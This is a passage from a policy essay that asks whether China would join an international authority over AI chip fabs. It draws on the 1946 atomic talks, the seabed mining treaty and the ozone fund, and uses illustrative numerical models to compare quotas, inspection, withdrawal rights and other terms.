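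China's acceptance of inspectors under the 1996 test ban is also only limited evidence that it would accept them for chips. Under that treaty, an inspection follows a suspicious event and covers at most 1,000 square kilometres. A chip authority's inspectors would have to look for a building that might be in any industrial district, with no explosion to narrow the search. They might rely partly on chips that reported their own location, which the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of selling.

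China has a weaker case against inspectors than the Soviet Union had. It would probably bargain over who could order a search and what evidence they would need, as Sha did in Geneva, rather than reject inspection altogether.

### Control of the authority

China would have a stronger case against giving up control than the Soviet Union had. A hostile vote on chip quotas could harm China's economy within a year or two, whereas Vyshinsky was defending an atomic power industry that did not yet exist.

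The governments that now restrict China's access to chips would have votes in the authority, and Beijing would have good reason to expect them to use those votes to maintain the restrictions.

The danger would depend on how votes were allocated. The largest contributors would be Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which have the leading fabs, and perhaps the Netherlands and Japan, which make the machines. All of them have close security ties with Washington, so China would be more isolated in such a group than the Soviet Union was in the Atomic Energy Commission. But if each country had one vote, China could hope for a majority, since it found 28 partners for its own AI organisation. The United States would then have to fear being outvoted, and its companies and those of its friends own most of the leading fabs.

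Taiwan raises a problem that had no equivalent in 1946. Beijing regards the island as part of China and would object to any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier signature illegal and void. Beijing might also object to a foreign-dominated body taking title to TSMC's fabs, which stand on land that China claims. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, so diplomats could probably find acceptable wording for its membership, but agreeing on who could legally transfer the fabs would be harder.

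China does have leverage, because it dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which the authority would need. It has already restricted exports of them in disputes with Washington. The Soviet Union had no such leverage over Oak Ridge. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the threat to reimpose controls on rare earths as one that could wreck the two countries' trade truce. A hostile majority would therefore risk some retaliation, although other countries could develop new sources given several years.

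### The prospect of catching up alone

China's alternative to joining is worse than Stalin's was, because China is probably further from success and has to catch a leader that keeps improving.

The earlier calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose that a lagging state gets 0.1 units a year while it is behind, and has a 70 per cent chance of getting 0.45 a year once it tries to catch up. Inside the authority it gets 0.35 a year if the authority keeps its word, which has a chance of p, and 0.05 otherwise. Over 15 years, joining is worth

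15 × [0.35p + 0.05(1 − p)] = 0.75 + 4.5p.

If the state expects to catch up in year 3, staying out is worth 4.44, so it joins only if p is above 82 per cent. If it expects to catch up in year 10, staying out is worth 2.725, so it joins if p is above 44 per cent. With a 25-year horizon, the thresholds rise to about 89 and 66 per cent. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that a state in China's position could join an authority it only half trusted, while one in Stalin's position needed to be almost certain.

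McGuire said at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this belief would determine its answer even if it were mistaken. Beijing can also point to successes that foreigners doubted, starting with its 1964 atomic bomb. Officials who have spent a decade and tens of billions of dollars on self-reliance will be reluctant to report that it has failed.

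On the evidence in late 2026, China's case for relying on itself is thus weaker than Moscow's was in 1946, though its leaders may feel just as strongly about it. A few more years without good memory or EUV machines might change their minds, but a working EUV machine in 2028 would probably make them much less interested in joining a chip authority.

### The case for expecting China to join

China gains more from this supply chain than the Soviet Union gained from American atomic plants. It was ASML's largest market in 2024, with more than a third of the company's sales, and it assembles much of the world's electronics. An authority that guaranteed China's supply of chips and machines would protect trade China already wants to keep. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China badly needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

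Chinese leaders also talk about the dangers of AI in a way that Stalin did not talk about the bomb. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, at the same summit, opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. If Xi fears an uncontrolled race, joining the authority is worth more to China than the calculation above suggests. But calling for cooperation commits China to little, and the lagging side in a race usually has more to gain from slowing it down. Xi has not offered to slow any Chinese programme in return.

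China would most likely respond with something between acceptance and Stalin's refusal. It would probably praise international cooperation, insist on working through the United Nations, and ask for an end to export controls as the first step. It might accept a register of chips and some inspection, but would probably try to keep SMIC and the lithography programme under Chinese ownership. The Soviet Union took much the same position in June 1947, when it accepted periodic inspection but not foreign ownership.

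Beijing could also give a much more favorable answer if it expected Washington to refuse. As long as an American president opposes global AI rules, China can endorse almost any international scheme without having to implement it, just as Zhou could propose in 1963 to destroy all nuclear weapons. An offer to discuss the legal transfer of SMIC's fabs would be harder to dismiss as insincere, because SMIC and its backers in the government would resist it immediately.

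## Terms that could make joining attractive to the lagging side

China would probably try to keep its fabs and lithography programme out of foreign hands, but better terms might change its mind. The 1946 talks give little guidance on which terms would work, because the United States never improved its offer to Stalin. Two later negotiations are more useful. In the law of the sea talks, countries without the technology asked for international ownership themselves. In the ozone layer talks, China and India stayed out of a treaty until richer countries changed it.

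### The seabed mining company

In the 1970s mining companies hoped to collect lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper and cobalt from the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. Only a few countries, nearly all industrial, were developing the machines to do this. Developing countries had a large majority at the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, and they demanded an international mining company that would belong to a new International Seabed Authority and mine on behalf of all countries. The treaty named this company the Enterprise.

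The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave developing countries much of what they wanted. Members would finance the first mine of the Enterprise, the international seabed mining company, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market.

President Reagan had set out his conditions in January 1982, including that the Enterprise must not monopolise the minerals (Reagan Library, 1982). The conference adopted the convention anyway on 30 April, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions, and on 9 July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, to a voting system that gave the United States too little influence, and to amendments that could bind it without its consent. He also pointed out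 that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output (Reagan Library, 1982). Later he opposed spending United Nations money on the commission that was preparing the mining rules. The majority had been able to write the treaty without being able to make the countries with the capital and the machines take part.

In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a second agreement by 121 votes to 0, with Russia and six other countries abstaining, according to a note to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The text in the United Nations' *1994 Agt on Part XI* (1994) kept the Enterprise but removed most of what would have made it powerful.

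| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the first mine | Members must provide it | No member has to pay, and the Enterprise starts through joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market, and governments promise to help |
| Production | Limits to protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No limits, and a fund for poorer countries that lose exports |
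| Council decisions | A two-thirds or three-quarters vote, or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, unless a majority of any chamber objects |

Four of the largest investors in seabed mining form a chamber, a group of Council members with a common interest, so three of them can block a decision. The 1994 agreement also reserves a Council seat for the United States if it ever joins. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* argues that these rules would let Washington block most important decisions and that they meet all of Reagan's objections, but the United States still has not joined.

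In the seabed talks, the developing countries wanted international ownership because most of them had votes and no mining programme of their own. China has a chip programme and would expect little support from the other chipmaking states, so the talks are better evidence of how Brazil or Indonesia would respond to a chip authority. The talks also show that finance and compulsory technology transfer, which attract the lagging side, can drive the leader away. That risk may be somewhat smaller for AI chips. Reagan said that demand did not yet justify seabed mining, so the United States lost little at the time by refusing the treaty, but it might have urgent reasons to want an agreement on AI chips. On the other hand, a chip authority might require the leader to hand over working factories, whereas the seabed treaty did not require anyone to hand over a working mine.

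### The ozone fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. It let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay their cuts by ten years. China, with twelve CFC factories, and India, with four, stayed out. They wanted rich countries to pay for the change, since rich countries had caused most of the damage.

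At a meeting in London in June 1990 the members agreed to most of this. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the terms:

- A fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 would pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes, with up to $80 million more as further countries joined.
- Rich countries would end their use of CFCs by 2000, while poorer ones kept their ten-year grace period.
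- Spending decisions needed a majority of the rich members and a majority of the poorer ones, and each group had seven seats on the fund's committee.
- Members would take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes and technology on favourable terms.

The amended treaty also made a poorer country's ability to meet its obligations depend on the money and technology arriving. If they did not arrive, the country could report that it was unable to comply, and the treaty's procedure against violators would stop until the members met to consider the case. This is a useful model for any lagging power that fears it will keep its side of a bargain and receive nothing.

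The treaty combined these rewards with a threat. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to non-members in 1993. They also planned to ban non-members' products that contained CFCs.

The Chinese and Indian delegates said in London that they would recommend joining the Montreal Protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, although *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) dates both signings to June 1990. Pfluger attributes China's decision mainly to economic growth. Chinese exporters wanted to keep selling refrigerators abroad, and China's environment agency gained money and authority by running the fund's projects. India was more reluctant because it feared becoming dependent on chemicals it could not make.

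A fund the size of the ozone treaty's would not interest China today. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the fund could reach $240 million in its first three years, with a quarter coming from the United States. The total is about half of 1 per cent of China's third national chip fund. The ozone treaty also took no factories away from their owners, and rich countries gained nothing from China's continued use of CFCs, whereas many American officials want China to stay behind in chips. Pfluger concludes that other treaties are unlikely to reproduce the ozone treaty's mix of affordable payments and credible trade bans.

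But the terms themselves could carry over, and advocates of AI treaties have proposed something similar. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, draws on earlier proposals for international governance of civilian AI when it discusses sharing AI resources and technology as an incentive for countries that are not at the forefront.

The fund's later history shows how such a promise can weaken. By 1999, when developing countries had to freeze their CFC use, it had paid out about $900 million, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that its budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million. The treaty's expert panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In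 November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, and allAfrica reports that nearly half of that was left over from before.

### A share of the output and a vote over it

A guaranteed share of the authority's chips would give China an alternative to catching up alone. The share would have to rise over time, because a fixed quota can keep a latecomer behind. The treaty might give China 25 per cent for five years, then automatically raise its share to 45 per cent. It would also have to guarantee a minimum number of chips, so that a majority could not shrink China's supply by cutting total output. The percentages would have to apply separately to each new generation of chips.

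Under a rising quota for China, the United States would have to give up computing power that its own companies and armed forces wanted. It would also be tempted to honour the low early share and leave when the higher one came due. China would therefore have the least reason to trust the promise in the later years, when its share would be most valuable.

A blocking vote on allocation would help with that by addressing the fear of a permanent hostile majority. The chip authority could copy the ozone fund and require a majority of the members with leading fabs and a majority of those without. This would protect China only if the other members without leading fabs shared its interests, and many of them might approve an allocation that gave them more and China less. Beijing would probably ask for its own veto over any cut in its share, though it settled for a higher voting threshold in the test-ban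 talks.

The main drawback of such a veto for the leader is that the leader could no longer cut off a member it suspected of cheating. The treaty could reduce this problem by having a separate body decide on violations. It would also have to specify what happens when members fail to agree. If the agreed shares continued automatically, a blocking vote would protect China's supply, but if deliveries stopped until everyone agreed, any member with a veto could withhold its agreement to force concessions from the others.

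### A step that the leader cannot take back

China would want the leading side to do something early and irreversible, for much the same reason that Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed. Some concessions could be reversed. The American government could still seize a fab in Arizona after its title was transferred. An EUV machine delivered to Shanghai would depend on foreign parts and service, so its suppliers could partly reverse the concession by withdrawing them.

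Chips are a better candidate. A large stock of advanced chips would be hard to recover once it was in Chinese data centres, but it would lose much of its value within a few years. The leader would therefore give up something real but limited. The risk is that China would take the chips, use them for three years to train AI models and improve its own chip designs, and never hand over a fab.

The two sides could reduce this risk by making the exchange in smaller steps. Each delivery of chips could follow the transfer of one Chinese production line, so that neither side had much more at stake than the other. That works poorly when most of the value lies in one asset that can't be divided, such as China's first reliable EUV process, which China would be reluctant to hand over for any single shipment.

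### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for managed access, a country can lock away papers, cover equipment and switch off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive site, as long as it shows by other means that nothing banned is there. Applied to chip fabs, managed access would address the fear that inspectors will learn more than they need, and it would protect American and Taiwanese fabs as well as Chinese ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement, in which a small group of experts from each country works under strict information security so that chip designs do not leak.

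If China covered the serial number on a lithography machine, it would protect a supplier from sanctions. But the leader would be less certain of what China had, because inspectors could not trace where the machine came from or tell whether others like it were missing.

To avoid this, inspectors could record the number and the authority could keep it secret from member governments. China would then have to trust the authority's staff, as the Soviet Union would have had to in 1946. An American promise not to punish past suppliers might be worth more, and the United States would give up only the chance to penalise smuggling that had already happened.

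### Export controls and know-how

Lifting export controls, which Beijing already requests, would lessen China's distrust of the authority and give China chips and machines while the authority was being set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which controls would loosen for countries whose assurances inspectors could verify. According to the paper, China might see the proposal as hostile, but the controls then in force offered it no way out of them. That has since become less true, because Washington now licenses some sales of the H200.

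Relief from export controls could fail as an incentive because Beijing doesn't want the goods. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was unsure whether China would accept the H200 if Washington approved it. Beijing's later restrictions confirmed his doubts. To matter much, relief would have to include machines and the latest chips, but selling machines to a member that might leave would be the leader's greatest risk.

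Shared know-how is probably the most attractive term the leader could offer, because it would bring China closer to the frontier even if the authority collapsed. For the same reason, it is the hardest to win support for in Washington. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Companies would object too. The seabed treaty tried to compel private firms to sell their technology, which was one reason the United States refused to sign.

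The Montreal Protocol's negotiators allowed its ozone fund to cover patents, designs and royalties, so the owners of technology could expect payment. A chip authority could buy licences in the same way, but much of the skill lies with experienced engineers. If those engineers withheld what they know, China would get little more than manuals for its money.

### A research programme and a right to leave

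The consultants of 1946 would have let countries keep small research reactors. The equivalent for chips would be a national research line where Chinese engineers could keep working on EUV without making chips in quantity. This would leave China less helpless if the authority failed, and the government would not have to disband teams it had spent a decade building.

A research line would have to be very small, or it could produce chips in large numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that it processed 1,000 wafers a month and that each wafer held 30 working dies. It would make 360,000 dies a year, enough for 180,000 of Huawei's two-die chips, or about an eighth of the company's estimated output for 2026. A cap of 50 wafers a month would remove most of this danger, but it would also make the line less useful to China, because engineers learn to reduce defects by processing many wafers. A legal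 programme would also make a secret one harder for the leader to detect, because purchases of lenses, light sources and coatings would no longer be suspicious in themselves.

China might also ask for a right to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that its supreme interests are at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A right to leave would make it safer to accept majority decisions, since a member could escape a majority that abused its power. But it would also let a member learn from the authority, leave, and use that knowledge against the others.

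*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats this as an especially serious danger. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, but a country that joined, built up its own chip industry and then withdrew could keep making new ones long after that. The treaty could require two years' notice and make the departing country give up the authority's fabs on its soil. Neither condition would stop a government prepared to seize the fabs.

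### What the terms do to the calculation

In the earlier calculation, a state that expected to catch up in five years refused to join, because staying out was worth 4.75 over 15 years and joining was worth 4.35. Let s be its yearly share while the authority keeps its word, p the chance that the authority does so, and f the fallback, which is what the state gets each year if the promise fails. It joins when

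15[ps + (1 − p)f] > 4.75.

The table shows how far each number would have to move if the others stayed the same. All of them are invented, as before.

| | Original value | Value at which refusal turns into joining |
|---|---|---|
| Share, s | 0.35 | about 0.383 |
| Trust, p | 0.80 | about 0.889 |
| Fallback, f | 0.05 | about 0.183 |

Small improvements in all three would also be enough to make joining attractive. With a share of 0.36, trust of 0.85 and a fallback of 0.10, joining is worth 4.815.

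A quota that starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.45 after five years averages 0.383 over 15 years, which just reaches the lagging state's threshold. But the leader expected 7.95 units over the same period without an authority, or 0.53 a year. If it insisted on at least that much, and the lagging state on 0.383, only about 9 per cent of the output would remain for the rest of the world. Members such as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would be very unlikely to accept that, so offering the lagging state a bigger share probably cannot secure an agreement unless the leader also values avoiding a race.

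An early delivery of chips can also close the gap, but only if the authority does not later deduct it from the state's quota. The state needs another 0.4 units, which a one-off delivery of about five months of world output would provide. If the authority did deduct the delivery, the state would benefit from it only if the promise failed, which has a 20 per cent chance. The delivery would then have to be worth 2 units, or two years of world output, which is impossible. An early delivery might also make the state trust the leader more, which the calculation leaves out.

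### Why a better fallback helps a member break away

A state's fallback is what it would have outside the authority after giving up its own programme. The fallback is the same whether other members break the agreement or the state itself leaves, so a term that protects an honest member against betrayal also reduces what a dishonest member would lose by betraying the others.

Suppose that ten years remain and the authority is keeping its word. Staying is worth 3.5. A state that leaves gets f a year for r years while it finishes its own programme, and then an expected 0.375 a year, as in the earlier calculation. Leaving pays if

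rf + (10 − r) × 0.375 > 3.5, or r < 0.25 / (0.375 − f).

With a fallback of 0.05, the state gains by leaving only if it can finish within about nine months, while a fallback of 0.183 extends that limit to about sixteen months. A retained research programme would increase this danger in a second way, by shortening the time the state needed.

Raising the share doesn't have this drawback. At 0.383 a year, staying for ten years is worth 3.83, more than the 3.75 the state could expect even if it finished its programme on the day it left. If it already knew that the programme had succeeded, it could expect 0.45 a year outside, and only a share of about 0.45 would keep it in. The temptation to leave grows as the lagging state's engineers improve, which is a strong argument for a rising quota.

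The leader therefore has reason to offer chips, even though they are expensive, rather than know-how or permission to do research. China would prefer the know-how and the permission, because the leader could cut off a supply of chips but couldn't take back skills China had already gained. A compromise would probably need some of both, with chips in the early years and wider access to know-how only after the authority controlled most of the world's new fabs.

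### Joining before or after catching up

The share needed to persuade a lagging state depends heavily on when it receives the offer. The thresholds below assume trust of 0.80 and a fallback of 0.05.

| When the state expects to catch up | Share needed to make joining worthwhile |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 0.31 |
| In 5 years | 0.38 |
| In 3 years | 0.41 |
| It already has | 0.55 |

If the two states were equal and had the same doubts about the authority, each would demand 0.55 of the output, and together they would demand more than the whole. No division of chips could then satisfy both, so an agreement would require greater trust or a shared fear of the race. By this measure, the leader should make its offer as early as it can.

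Waiting has some advantages, however. Inspectors would have no weakness to discover in a state that had caught up. The two sides could also hand over similar fabs on the same day, which would ease the dispute about who goes first. But the longer China waited, the more it would have to give up under an ownership treaty, unlike the test ban, which let it keep its weapons.

A grace period like the ozone treaty's could combine the two. China could join now, receive chips from the start, and transfer its fabs only after ten years. It could continue its EUV programme for most of that time. This is the most dangerous version of the bargain for the leader, because it would be supplying China while China built the means to do without those supplies. The treaty could supply chips only if China kept to yearly limits on the growth of its production, but once China was nearly self-sufficient, it would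 have little to lose by breaking them.

### Inspected quotas on national plants

If China will not give up its fabs on any terms, the obvious alternative is to let every country keep its own fabs but limit how many AI chips it makes. Inspectors would count wafers and check which chips were on them. The Soviet Union's 1947 plan also left plants in national hands under inspection, so a lagging power would probably find this easier to accept than international ownership. Similarly, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let members keep making AI chips under supervision, and it lists being able to do so without other states acting to stop them as a reason to join.

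National ownership gives a state a much better fallback. If the agreement collapsed, the state would still have the fabs that gave it 0.2 units a year before it joined. With a share of 0.35 and trust of 0.80, joining would be worth 4.80, slightly more than staying out.

But a quota on national plants only permits China to produce chips. China could not make close to 35% of the world's output today, however high its limit, so the agreement would also have to guarantee that other members sell it the difference. China would still depend on foreign governments for most of its best chips, but no foreign board would decide whether SMIC could build a new fab within the limit.

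The leader's companies would keep their property, so nobody would have to buy out TSMC or Intel. But the leader would lose the clear warning that international ownership was supposed to provide. Advanced fabs make phone processors as well as AI chips, and a country that owned its fabs could switch them from one to the other within months, using its own staff. Under international ownership, it would have to seize the fabs first, and it would lose the foreign engineers. China also has reason to worry about this, because the United States and its allies have many more advanced fabs and could exceed their limits faster and by much more.

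*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that monitoring is feasible because the chip supply chain is narrow, although it acknowledges China's growing domestic industry as an exception. If monitoring proved impossible, one fallback would be to ban new AI chips. A ban would not solve the problem of access, because inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they weren't making AI chips. It would also remove the supply of chips that made joining attractive.

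Governments could also keep existing fabs in national hands under inspected quotas and let the authority own only those built after the treaty. Since chips go out of date quickly, the authority's fabs might make most of the world's AI computing power within a decade, without any country handing over a working fab. The leader might find this easier to accept than China would. China would keep its current fabs, which it hopes to replace, but the authority would own the EUV fabs that China has not yet managed to build.
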